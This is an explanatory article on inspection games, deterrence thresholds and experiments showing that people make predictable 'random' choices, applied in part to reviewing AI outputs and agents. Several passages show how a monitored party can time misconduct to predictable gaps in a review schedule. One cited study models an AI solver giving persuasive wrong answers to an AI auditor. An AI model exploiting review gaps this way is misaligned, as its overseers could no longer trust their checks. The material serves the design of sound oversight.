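# People are poor randomizers: what this means for inspection and review schedules, including the review of AI outputs

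## What a review schedule is for and when it must be unpredictable

Random inspection means checking part of a body of work, goods or conduct and letting chance decide which part. Tax offices audit some returns, ticket inspectors board some trains, and firms that use AI systems have people read some of the outputs. The subject draws on statistics to work out how much a small sample reveals about the whole, and on game theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different interests make choices. It also draws on psychology, because a person often picks the items by hand, and people who try to pick at random leave patterns, mainly by avoiding repeats. The harm such a pattern does depends on the purpose of the checks and on who can see them.

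Some checkers can check everything. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* contrasts American airports, where officers inspect every traveller's baggage, with the New York subway, where they search passengers' bags only occasionally and without warning. Most checkers don't have time to check everything, so they need a review schedule, a rule or habit for deciding which items, places or times to check. A schedule's inspection rate, the average share of items or days that the checker covers, is the easiest thing to measure about it, but two schedules with the same rate can perform very differently.

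### Estimating an error rate and deterring a cheat

Suppose a manager wants to know how many of 1,000 files contain a mistake. She checks 100, finds 6 bad ones and estimates the error rate at 6%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. She needs a representative sample so that her estimate is unbiased, but she doesn't need to keep the selection secret. She could take every tenth file and announce the plan a year ahead, and the estimate would be sound as long as mistakes don't recur every ten files.

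An announced review plan becomes worthless once a clerk is hiding something, because he will put the bad files among those that won't be checked. *Inspection games*, a survey chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), starts from an ordinary statistical test and explains that it becomes a game when the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal illegal acts. The chapter's examples include arms control, insurance auditing and environmental surveillance. The inspector's aims also change. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) puts deterrence first. If illegal activity happens anyway, the inspector wants to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

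A sample can be representative without being unpredictable, or the reverse. Checking every tenth file gives a representative sample, but anyone who knows the rule can predict which files will be checked. A customs officer who opens half of the large crates and one in fifty of the small ones, chosen by lottery, is hard to predict, but the raw share of bad crates in his sample is a poor guide to the whole shipment. He may have good reasons to check higher-value targets more often, and he can correct the estimate if he has recorded each crate's chance of selection. Giving every item the same chance of selection, independently of the others, makes the sample both representative and unpredictable.

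The conditional inspection probability measures how predictable a schedule is. It is the chance of a check on a given item or day for someone who knows the past checks. A schedule has independence when past checks give no information about the next one. The conditional inspection probability then always equals the inspection rate. A clerk deciding whether to cheat this afternoon cares about the conditional probability, which a manager can't see from the monthly total because it shows only the inspection rate.

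### When misconduct pays

Let g be the gain from misconduct that is not inspected, L the loss to someone caught by an inspection, and q the conditional probability of inspection. If every inspection detects misconduct, the expected payoff from misconduct is (1 − q)g − qL, so misconduct is worthwhile only when q is below g/(g + L).

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) adds a private moral cost to the same expression, so a person offends only if the expected payoff is at least as large as that cost. The threshold g/(g + L) therefore applies to someone without scruples, and most people need less deterring. In the model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspection catches a violator only with probability d, so qd, rather than q, must reach that threshold. A reviewer who misses half of all faults therefore has to check twice as often as one who misses none.

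Suppose a reviewer checks one day in five on average but dislikes checking two days running, so the chance of a check on the day after another is only 5%. Days after a check make up a fifth of all days, so the chance x on the remaining days must satisfy 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8x = 0.2, which gives x = 23.75%. If misconduct brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

| Schedule and day | Share of days | Chance of a check | Expected payoff of misconduct |
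|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw, any day | 100% | 20% | −1.00 |
| Human schedule, day after a check | 20% | 5% | +0.50 |
| Human schedule, other days | 80% | 23.75% | −1.375 |

The independent schedule deters offending every day. The human schedule has the same number of checks but fails to deter on the day after each one. Over 250 working days, someone who offends only on those days does so about 50 times and is caught two or three times. If he gains 1 from each undetected offence and loses 9 each time he is caught, and being caught changes nothing else, he ends the year about 25 ahead.

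Once someone adapts to a predictable schedule, it biases the reviewer's estimate of misconduct as well as undermining deterrence. Only 5% of her checks fall on days when he offends, so her sample shows misconduct on 5% of days, when the true figure is 20%.

The habit is sometimes harmless. With a gain of 1, the human schedule does worse than the independent one only if the loss is between 4 and 19, which puts the threshold between 20% and 5%. If the loss is larger than 19, even a 5% chance of a check deters. A milder dislike of repeats might not matter either. In the original example, the reviewer could let the chance on the day after a check fall to 10%, half her average, without opening a gap in deterrence.

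The uneven human schedule is better within a narrow range of losses. At a loss of 3.5 the threshold is 22.2%, so an independent 20% rate never deters, while the human schedule, at 23.75%, still deters on four days in five. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues for making checks uneven on purpose. When auditors are few and audits unlikely, taxpayers may cheat on everything. An authority that announces which items it will audit with certainty probably deters cheating on at least those items. Unpredictability is worthwhile only if the checker has enough checks to keep the chance of a check above the threshold everywhere she cares about.

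### The inspection game

So far the inspection rate has been a given, but checks cost money, and a checker who never finds anything will be tempted to stop. The standard model of this is the inspection game, in which a worker decides whether to violate a rule and a checker decides whether to inspect. Let a check cost c and catching a violation earn the checker a reward r, larger than c. In each cell below, the worker's payoff comes first.

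| | Checker looks | Checker does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Worker violates | −L, r − c | g, 0 |
| Worker complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the worker always complies, the checker stops checking to save effort. The worker then starts violating the rules, the checker resumes checking, and the worker goes back to complying. The stable solution is for each to use a mixed strategy, which sets the probability of each action and leaves the action itself to chance.

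Each side's probability is the one that makes the other side indifferent. If the worker violates with probability v, the checker is indifferent between looking and not looking when vr − c = 0, so v = c/r. The worker is indifferent between violating and complying when the checker looks with probability g/(g + L), which is also the deterrence threshold. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same pair in slightly different notation, with a single penalty in place of g + L.

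The violation rate, c/r, does not depend on the worker's gain g or loss L. If c = 1, r = 5, g = 1 and L = 9, the worker violates 20% of the time and the checker looks 10% of the time. Raising L to 19 lowers the checking rate to 5% but leaves the violation rate at 20%. Heavier penalties therefore reduce inspections in equilibrium without reducing violations. Tsebelis (1989) drew this conclusion in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* and used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a police patrol as a risk that, like the weather, does not respond to what one does. According to Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. In the example, halving the cost of a check would therefore halve the violation rate.

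The equilibrium only partly predicts what people do. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version with real theft between participants, for 15 rounds under a light penalty and 15 under a heavy one. The theory predicted that the heavy penalty would cut inspection from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%, but both fell. Among those who played under the light penalty first, theft fell from 54–66% of decisions to 33–46%, and inspection from 48–56% to 31–40% (the ranges cover the middle half of the rounds). When the order was reversed, both rates were higher overall but again lower under the heavy penalty. Inspection changed in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. In the simulation that fitted best, about half the weight in each decision was random noise.

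Friehe and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One participant could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the probability of detection. When a participant had set the sanction deliberately, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions. The enforcers paid for monitoring and earned nothing for catching someone, so the experiment is not a clean test of the game in the table, but it does suggest that real checkers respond to more than cost and reward.

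Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers. In an infinite population, crime and inspection cycle forever and average out at the equilibrium values. In a finite one, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours. Crime was very likely to be the one that disappeared when penalties were either very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they were in between. How far these results apply to real inspectorates depends on whether people there learn by imitation in a similar way.

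The same game arises in training AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI "solver" that may give a persuasive wrong answer and an AI "auditor" that gives up some reward to check it. They find a single mixed equilibrium, in which a stiffer penalty for the solver again means less auditing. By an incentive they mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable; the model need not reason about rewards. Training does not settle into this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training. This cut a small coding model's hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%.

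### Committing to the draw

In the one-day-in-five example an independent 20% rate stopped all misconduct, yet in the game's equilibrium the worker violates with probability c/r however heavy the penalty. The results differ because the checker in the example has committed to her rate. In the game the checker is free to stop looking when everyone behaves, and the worker knows it. A checker who has bound herself to a probability at or above the threshold cannot relax, so the worker has nothing to gain by violating. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

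In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out the mathematics of commitment for an inspector who has fewer checks than periods to cover. The inspected party can count her visits. She commits to letting a "roulette wheel" decide in each period whether to inspect, an idea von Stengel takes from the game theorist Michael Maschler. The probabilities are the same as without commitment, but the inspected party now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, he violates the rules in every remaining period, up to the number of violations he intended.

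A fixed quota has a weakness that randomness cannot remove. With three periods, one check and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector's best plan is to check in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with 1/4 and in the third with 1/2. But once she has used the check, the probability of inspection in any remaining period is zero.

Offices create the same problem when they promise one random check a week. If they draw the day fairly from Monday to Friday, the inspection rate is 20%, as before. But anyone who sees the check happen knows there won't be another that week, which leaves an average of two days in five predictably free of checks. By this measure the fair weekly draw is worse than the reviewer who dislikes repeats. A separate draw each morning, with a 20% chance of a check, removes these predictable days. It also makes the workload uneven, because the number of checks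 over 250 days averages 50 but will often fall anywhere between 44 and 56.

### Catching at least one of several faults

Deterrence can fail, and some faults are unintentional. The checker then wants to know how likely she is to find at least one of k bad items. If she inspects each item with probability p, and a check finds a fault with probability d, each bad item escapes with probability 1 − pd. If the draws are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − pd)^k, so she catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − pd)^k.

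A low review rate will probably catch at least one fault if there are many. A reviewer who reads 5% of items and spots 80% of the faults in them has a 4% chance of catching a single bad item. With 10 bad items, her chance of catching at least one is 34%. With 50 it is 87%, and with 74 or more it exceeds 95%. A low rate will usually miss a fault that is rare or that does all its damage the first time it occurs.

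The formula assumes that bad items are as likely to be checked as everything else. Someone who can choose when they occur can lower that probability, p, by picking the times when a check is least likely given what he knows. If each day has an independent 20% chance of a check and checks never miss, ten violations on separate days have an 89% chance of being caught at least once. If all ten fall on days after a check in the human schedule, when the chance of another check is 5%, that figure drops to 40%.

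### What an exploiter needs

To exploit a pattern, a person needs to see past checks or have a cue to coming ones, such as a calendar entry or a hire car outside the gate. Without either, he faces only the average chance of a check. In a single-round experiment by Friehe and colleagues, would-be takers had no history to study. They knew the sanction but not the detection probability, and their guesses missed the true value by 33 to 38 percentage points on average. A history can quickly help someone detect a pattern. Suppose he sees 14 checks over about 70 working days, and none is followed by another the next day. If each day had an independent 20% chance of a check, that would happen only about 4% of the time.

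He also needs a reason to act on what he sees. A tired clerk's typing errors do not move to the days when nobody is checking, so a reviewer looking for them can keep almost any schedule, as long as her habits do not happen to line up with the errors (for example, never checking on Fridays, when the clerk is most tired).

It matters just as much whether the inspected party can choose when to break the rules. A trader with a false invoice to book can wait for a day when inspection is unlikely, but a furnace that leaks all year will be leaking whenever the inspector comes. The inspected party may also be able to hide things at short notice. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* starts from the intuition that surprise is particularly effective against this kind of avoidance because it catches people off guard. If the inspected party can observe the schedule, has a motive to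 exploit it and is free to wait, the reviewer should compare the threshold g/(g + L), adjusted for faults she would miss, with the lowest conditional inspection probability in her schedule.

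## Laboratory tests: people asked to produce random sequences

In the standard test of how well people randomize, a person calls out, types or clicks a long series of digits or coin flips, and psychologists measure how much each choice depends on the ones before it. Wagenaar (1972), in *Sequential Response Bias*, set out the usual conditions. The experimenter explicitly asks for a random series, the series is too long to memorise, and the participant gets no feedback. No opponent tries to exploit patterns in the series, so the task measures a person's unaided attempt at randomness.

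### Few repeats, small steps and quick cycles

Wagenaar reviewed 15 experiments and found systematic patterns in all but one. In that experiment, Ross in 1955 had people stamp an X or an O on cards and concluded that they were good randomizers. Wagenaar suspected that it was easier to keep using the same stamp than to pick up the other, which would have offset the usual tendency to switch.

People asked to produce random sequences usually switch too often, so they produce too few repeats and too few long runs. This tendency is called alternation bias. In Wagenaar's experiment, eight students were asked to press buttons at random on panels with two to eight buttons, and they made 16,960 presses in all. On the three-button panel they made 376 runs of exactly two identical presses, where chance would give about 503, and 112 runs of three instead of 166. The bias grew with the number of buttons.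 The pace, which ranged from one press every half second to one every four seconds, made no significant difference.

Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, measure bias in two-option sequences by how often the symbol changes from one step to the next, which should be about 50% of the time in a random sequence. In the studies they collected, people who made up sequences switched 56% to 61% of the time on average, although a minority repeated too much. People who judged finished sequences rated those with about 60% switches as the most random. *The consistency of the subjective concept of randomness* reports the same preference when people adjusted streams of colours, shapes or tones until they looked or sounded as random as possible. A reviewer who checks whether her own schedule looks random is therefore likely to approve one that switches too often.

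With more than two options, people also take small steps, such as 7 after 6, and they cycle, choosing an option more readily the longer it has gone unchosen. Wagenaar's students tended to leave a gap between two presses of the same button just long enough to press every other button once. He compares this to drawing tickets, one for each option, from an urn without putting them back, and refilling the urn when it is empty. Nobody follows this pattern strictly, but the students did even out their choices over stretches of about seven presses, more or less regardless of how many buttons they had.

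### Predicting one person's next digit

Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, worked out how much each habit gives away. They used data from 830 people who each clicked 200 digits from 1 to 9 on a three-by-three keypad, one every 1.5 seconds. Their model gives every digit a weight, and the probability of a digit is its weight divided by the sum of all nine:

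weight = exp(ε·r + δ·d + β·log₂ g)

Here r is 1 for the digit just chosen and 0 for the rest, d is the distance on the keypad from the last digit, and g is how many choices ago the digit last came up (1 for the digit just chosen). A negative ε means the person avoids repeats, a negative δ means they prefer small steps, and a positive β means they cycle through the digits. If all three are zero, every digit has a probability of 1/9.

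The average estimates were −0.41 for repetition, −0.32 for distance and 0.77 for cycling. People differed widely in repetition (standard deviation 1.48), and some were more likely to repeat than the rest of the model would imply. They differed much less in cycling (standard deviation 0.37). If the cycling values follow a normal curve, as the model assumes, about 98% of people cycle to some degree.

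Angelike and Musch then counted how often the digit with the highest probability was the one the person chose next.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct next digits |
|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 11.1% |
| Repetition and switching between low and high digits (an older model) | 14.09% |
| Repetition and distance | 15.88% |
| Repetition, distance and cycling | 26.48% |

Knowing that someone avoids repeats rules out only one digit, so it can raise the chance of guessing their next digit from 1/9 to 1/8 at best. Knowing that they also cycle through the digits helps more, because it shows which of the other eight are more likely. Adding cycling to the model improved its predictions for 95% of the participants. Cycling is also visible without a model, since people took 16 choices on average to use every digit at least once, compared with about 25 in shuffled versions of their own sequences.

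Angelike and Musch estimated each person's values from the same 200 digits they then predicted, so the 26.48% is not a true forecast. With only three values per person, this probably inflated the figure only slightly, and an earlier experiment supports this. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) had 20 students produce two series of 300 digits, with a seven-minute rest between them. They collected the patterns in one series and used them to predict the other. Using the last seven digits, they predicted the next one correctly 27% of the time on average, and 46% of the time for the most predictable student. The 27% is slightly inflated too, because it was the best result from several lengths of history. Still, two quite different methods gave about the same figure, well over twice the rate of guessing.

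### The same habit in a review schedule

Suppose a reviewer oversees nine agents, which could be call-centre staff or AI systems. She reviews one agent a day and has reviewed each of them exactly once over the last nine days. She picks the next one by feel, and her chance of picking an agent is proportional to the number of days since its last review. The weights run from 1 to 9 and add up to 45, so the agent she reviewed yesterday has a 1/45 (2.2%) chance of a review today, and the most overdue agent has a 9/45 (20%) chance. A fair draw would give each agent an 11.1% chance.

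With the gain of 1 and loss of 9 from the earlier examples, misconduct has a positive expected payoff when the chance of a review is below 10%. The fair draw narrowly deters all nine agents. The reviewer's habit leaves four of them below the threshold, with chances of 2.2%, 4.4%, 6.7% and 8.9%. For the agent reviewed yesterday, the expected payoff of misconduct is 44/45 − 9/45, or about +0.78, compared with −0.11 under the fair draw. Although the order changes every day, an agent that has just been reviewed can always predict that another review is unlikely the next day.

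The weight in this example is illustrative, not taken from a real schedule, but it is consistent with the digit experiments. In Angelike and Musch's formula, a weight equal to the waiting time corresponds to a β of 0.69 with the other terms at zero, which is slightly less cycling than their average participant showed. With their average values for repetition and cycling, and distance left out, yesterday's agent would have a chance of about 1% and the most overdue agent about 21%.

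The experiments cannot show whether people cycle as strongly when they make one choice a day. A reviewer might forget whom she saw last week, which would weaken the habit, or consult a log that shows her who is overdue, which could strengthen it. The nearest evidence comes from *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series generation*, which reports that letting people see their past choices did not make their sequences more random overall, although it postponed the decline that sets in as they tire. On this evidence, a log does not remove the bias.

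### Coin flips are harder to predict

A reviewer who decides each morning whether to check at all has only two options, so her task is closer to making up coin flips. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, collected such flips online by asking people to write strings of eight, with 30 seconds per string. They said they would approve payment only if an algorithm could not confidently identify the flips as human. Some people typed the same string over and over, so the researchers dropped anyone who had used a string more than five times. That left 21,975 strings from 471 people.

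These people switched on 52.68% of flips, which is closer to 50% than in most earlier studies. The payment rule may partly explain this, since Falk and Konold mention experiments in which more motivating instructions led to results that were closer to random.

Kleinberg and colleagues then asked how well anyone could predict the eighth flip from the first seven. For each of the 128 possible openings, they recorded how often heads came next, and they used these frequencies to forecast strings they had held back. They scored each forecast by its squared error, the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.25. Using the recorded frequencies reduced it to 0.2439.

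The improvement looks small in squared error but is easier to judge in percentage points. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated, so that when the forecast is p, heads comes up with probability p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². The reduction of 0.0061 is therefore the average squared distance between the forecasts and 50%. Its square root is 0.078, so a typical forecast is about eight percentage points from 50%, at 42% or 58%.

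An eight-point edge is modest. If a checker inspects on half of all days, but the chance of a check typically falls to 42% on days when her pattern makes one less likely, she loses deterrence on those days only if the chance needed to deter lies between 42% and 50%. Some histories make the next choice easier to predict than the typical one does. After tails, heads, tails, people wrote heads 60% of the time. After three tails in a row, they wrote heads only 52% of the time, so they were more inclined to continue an alternation than to break a run. In older data from Rapoport and Budescu, which Kleinberg and colleagues print alongside their own, heads followed three tails 70% of the time.

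Theories of how people misjudge chance made poor predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues adapted two well-known models from behavioural economics, both based on the idea that people expect short sequences to balance out. In this task, the models achieved at most 13% of the frequency table's improvement. Someone trying to predict a reviewer's choices would thus do better to tabulate her past choices, if the record is long enough, than to assume that she balances them.

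A long record of one person's choices can allow better predictions than the frequency table suggests. Suppose half of all people switch 60% of the time and the other half switch 40% of the time. Anyone who knows which group a person belongs to can predict that person's next flip correctly 60% of the time. In the pooled data, switches and repeats are equally common, so predictions based on them are right only 50% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled data from 471 people, and earlier studies had found that most people repeat too little but some repeat too much.

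Short strings also hide patterns. Most participants wrote up to 400 flips in all, but each string started afresh after eight, so habits that take longer to show could not help a forecast. Wagenaar's two-button sequences ran to 106 presses each, and he put the odds of correctly predicting a press from the previous six at 61 to 39. He also pooled his students' sequences, and his odds are somewhat too high because he calculated them from the same presses he was predicting. These studies did not measure how much of an edge a forecaster would gain by following one person's on-or-off choices for months, but pooled strings of eight probably underestimate it.

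### How long a person's pattern lasts

A long record helps an exploiter only if the habits in it persist, and they seem to within a single session. *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* (2023) describes an experiment in which 388 people each made 1,000 choices between two options. About a third of them said they had changed their approach along the way, yet the paper reports only very small differences between the blocks of the session. The wording of the task mattered more, and people came closest to randomness when told to be irregular or to imagine tossing a coin, rather than simply to choose at random.

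A person's sequences remain recognisable a week later. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, had 115 people each call out two series of 300 digits, 40 minutes apart, and scored the similarity between every pair of series. A pair from the same person scored higher than a pair from two different people 96.5% of the time. Recognition was only slightly worse for the 20 people who came back after a week, although a real decline could go undetected in so small a group. The researchers also checked whether people were falling back on birth dates, postcodes and telephone numbers, and found no sign of it.

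Boger, Yousif and colleagues, in *Random behavior is stable across tasks and time*, tested the same people twice, a year apart, once with digits and once with random locations on a two-dimensional display. The number of repeats, average step size and number of direction changes all correlated between the two tests, with coefficients from 0.42 to 0.61. People who made unusually few repeats in the first test tended to make few in the second.

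Old habits were nevertheless a weak basis for prediction. With three guesses at each choice and a person's own values from a year earlier, the researchers were right 37.9% of the time for digits and 38.8% for locations. Without that person's data, they were right 36.4% and 35.2% of the time, so the personal record added 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. However, their model has no term for cycling, which was by far the most informative habit in Angelike and Musch's data, so a better model might have made more accurate predictions from the old records.

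The habits most people share are more worrying for a review schedule than a reviewer's personal habits. A new employee who has never seen the reviewer's past choices can guess that she will avoid whomever she checked last and turn to whoever is overdue. By watching her for a few weeks, he could learn how strongly she does so.

### Why people fail

In the theory of Jahanshahi and colleagues, habit links the options in memory, so that thinking of 3 brings 4 to mind. To be random, a person has to suppress both the strongest links and whatever he has just said. His capacity for this is limited, and patterns appear when he reaches the limit. In Baddeley's theory, a person instead applies learned routines, such as "go down by one". He compares each result with his recent choices and changes to another routine when the sequence begins to look too regular.

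Other explanations concern memory or a mistaken idea of chance. Falk and Konold point out that someone with unlimited memory could consider all his past choices and correct any imbalance, while someone with no memory would make each choice independently. Human memory lies in between, and people react to their last few choices. This fits a finding they cite, that people randomize better in a competitive game that occupies their memory. But memory can't easily explain why people also prefer too many switches when they can see the whole sequence. A mistaken idea of what randomness looks like seems a simpler explanation for that.

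In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) propose that people generate random items with the same mental process they use to make judgments in general. In this account, people move from the current item to a nearby one, favouring those they consider more likely, much as some statistical algorithms explore a range of possibilities. Successive items then resemble each other, which would account for the small steps.

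The researchers tested this idea with tasks for which people were unlikely to already have habits. In the first experiment, 20 people called out random heights of British men or women, once as if all heights were equally common and once according to how common each height really is. In the second, people learned a set of syllables arranged in a row or a grid and then produced them at random. The researchers compared each sequence with shuffled versions of itself.

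| Measure | Heights: people | Heights: shuffled | Syllables: people | Syllables: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the last item | 1.5% | 4.3% | 4% | 15% |
| Steps to a neighbouring item | 22% | 7% | 46% (row) | 29% (row) |
| Changes of direction | 47% | 65% | 66% | 70% |

The old biases appeared even with syllables people had just learned, which is hard to explain if the biases come from long practice. People also tended to keep moving in the same direction. They reversed direction 41% of the time from the middle of the range of heights, where chance would have them do so about half the time. In the grid of syllables, the small steps and this persistence disappeared, and only the avoidance of repeats was as strong as before.

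Castillo and colleagues next compared computer models of local sampling with one of routine-switching. Local sampling was the best fit for 14 of 20 people when all heights were equally common, and for 15 of 20 when heights followed the real distribution. With the row of syllables, routine-switching was the best fit for 19 of 20. The researchers think this last comparison gives routine-switching an advantage, because it assumes that people can form new routines within minutes. Taking all three conditions together, they conclude that local sampling is the better explanation.

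That conclusion depends heavily on the condition that used the real distribution of heights. The routine-switching model was built for equally likely options, so it could not reproduce a bell-shaped distribution and fitted very badly there. In the other two conditions alone, it performs best. The local sampling models also produced more repeats than people did in those two conditions. They may well explain why people move in small steps, but they don't yet explain why people avoid repeats, which matters more to someone who has just been inspected. Castillo and colleagues couldn't include the theory of inhibited habits because it had no computational version.

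The cause of these patterns matters to a manager mainly because it affects the remedy. A reviewer with a mistaken idea of chance could perhaps learn a better one. If the patterns come from how the mind brings up options, or from the limits of memory, instruction will help less and the reviewer will need an external source of randomness. None of the theories gives much reason to expect that a reviewer can make her choices independent of one another just by trying harder.

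### Are people's ideas of chance reasonable after all?

Some psychologists object to calling these patterns a bias. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the "bias" in human randomness perception*, argue that people's expectations are sensible because they see random events in short series. In 20 flips of a fair coin, four tails in a row and three tails followed by a head each appear 1.06 times on average. But three tails and a head appear at least once in about 75% of such series, and four tails in only about 47%. Runs of four tails can overlap, since five tails in a row contain two of them, so their appearances are concentrated in fewer series. Someone who has watched many short series is therefore right to expect four tails in a row in fewer of them than three tails followed by a head.

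In one experiment, 12 students watched 600 random zeros and ones in blocks of 20, then produced 600 of their own. Their sequences looked much like those of a fair coin when judged by whether a given pattern of four digits appeared in a block at all. This resemblance held for patterns of up to four or five digits but not for longer ones. However, runs of four identical digits were clearly too rare when judged by their average number of appearances.

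The objection is a good reason not to call people foolish about chance, but it does not make their schedules less predictable. An employee who has gone three days without a check wants to know how likely one is today. If the draws are independent, the likelihood is the inspection rate, however rare four-day gaps are in a short record. A reviewer who has correctly noticed that such gaps are uncommon, and so makes sure to check on the fourth day, makes that check predictable, and the employee knows to behave that day.

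## Games against an opponent who looks for patterns

Participants in the usual randomization task lose nothing by being predictable, but a reviewer loses something if someone is studying her schedule. Competitive games are closer to her situation. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who picks each side half the time, independently of earlier rounds, breaks even on average against any opponent. Any other way of playing can lose to an opponent who spots the pattern.

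### Machines that played matching pennies

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, built relay machines to play this game against their colleagues. Hagelbarger described his in 1956 in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) sets out its rules. The machine distinguished eight situations according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or switched its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation it kept a counter, which went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when switching would have. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so old plays soon stopped mattering. If the machine had won on both of its last two visits to a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won on one of them,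 it followed the counter with a probability of three in four. If it had lost on both, it chose at random.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). The lead is small, but far too large to be luck over so many plays. The win rate also understates how predictable the opponents were, because the machine made some of its choices at random, and those won only half the time on average. If a third of its choices were random, it must have won about 55% of the others.

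Shannon's machine was simpler, with about half as many relays as Hagelbarger's. His 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), lists the same eight situations but defines them by the human player's wins and losses. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. It beat Hagelbarger's machine by about 55 to 45.

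Breazu and colleagues simulated ten games between the two designs. Predictors of this kind need a record of earlier plays to work from, and after 50 plays Shannon's led by only 27 to 23 on average and was behind in three of the ten games. After 200 plays, it led by 113 to 87 on average.

### How counting produces a forecast

Modern predictors can work by simple counting. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18* describes a program he wrote for a class, which asked people to type "f" or "d" and guessed the next key. Pearce's *Aaronson Oracle* is a version that people can play online. It finds every earlier occurrence of the last four keys and guesses whichever key followed them more often.

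Suppose someone has typed these 20 keys: f d f f d f d d f d f d d f f d f d d f. The table shows how to forecast the next key from the last one, two or three keys.

| Most recent keys | Earlier occurrences | Followed by f | Followed by d | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 9 | 2 | 7 | d |
| d f | 6 | 2 | 4 | d |
| d d f | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |

Longer patterns can reveal subtler habits, but each one occurs less often. With two keys, there are 16 possible four-press patterns, so 20 presses contain an average of about one example of each. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that a table of counts comes close to the best possible forecast only when there is plenty of data for each pattern.

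Breazu and colleagues' program deals with scarce data by using the longest recent pattern that one choice has followed more often than the other. It also records whether each play won or lost. In 200 plays, it beat simulations of both 1950s machines by roughly 113 to 87.

Aaronson's program guessed 70% to 80% of keys correctly, and he couldn't beat it even though he knew exactly how it worked. It guessed only 50% of one student's keys correctly, and the student said he "just used his free will". Pearce says his version is typically right around 70% of the time. Neither says how many people or key presses these figures are based on, so they are rough.

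They are still far above what Kleinberg and colleagues achieved with pooled strings of made-up coin flips. Haste probably explains part of the gap, since Pearce tells people to type as fast as they can. The programs also follow one person through a long series. An employee with a year's log of one reviewer's checks is in the same position as Pearce's program and could do the counting by hand.

### Whether competition makes people more random

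Some evidence suggests that people randomize better against an opponent. Rapoport and Budescu reported in 1992 that the choices of people playing matching pennies depended less on their earlier ones, though the players apparently still used both options equally often. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), which describes a physics experiment that used people's choices as inputs, cites this advantage of competitive games. The experiment's organisers offered players a coin-matching game against a program that predicted each choice from, at most, the previous three.

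Even when people randomize better, a decent predictor can still beat them. Tian and colleagues had 30 volunteers play 150 rounds of matching pennies against a program that models how far ahead a player is thinking. A simple player expects the opponent to repeat its last choice, a more sophisticated player expects the opponent to anticipate that, and so on. The program estimates how each person moves between these levels after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. When the computer chose at random instead, the same people roughly broke even. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another program that beat people by exploiting regularities in how they play.

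*Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) is the most detailed test of how competition affects people's randomness. Students first made 200 choices of rock, paper or scissors, trying to be as random as possible. They then played 200 rounds against a computer, and finally made another 200 random choices. In each round they had half a second to press a key. Each player started the game with 100 points, gained one for a win and lost one for a defeat.

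For two groups, the computer searched each student's past choices, wins and losses for patterns and used those patterns to play against the student. One of these groups was told nothing about this method, while the other was warned that the computer would try to predict their choices and that they had to be as random as possible to win. For a control group, the computer mostly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, departing from the cycle at random.

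| Group | Students | Beat the computer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-seeking computer, no warning | 51 | 3 | 75.8 |
| Pattern-seeking computer, warning | 48 | 4 | 78.8 |
| Cycling computer, no warning | 42 | 31 | 140.1 |

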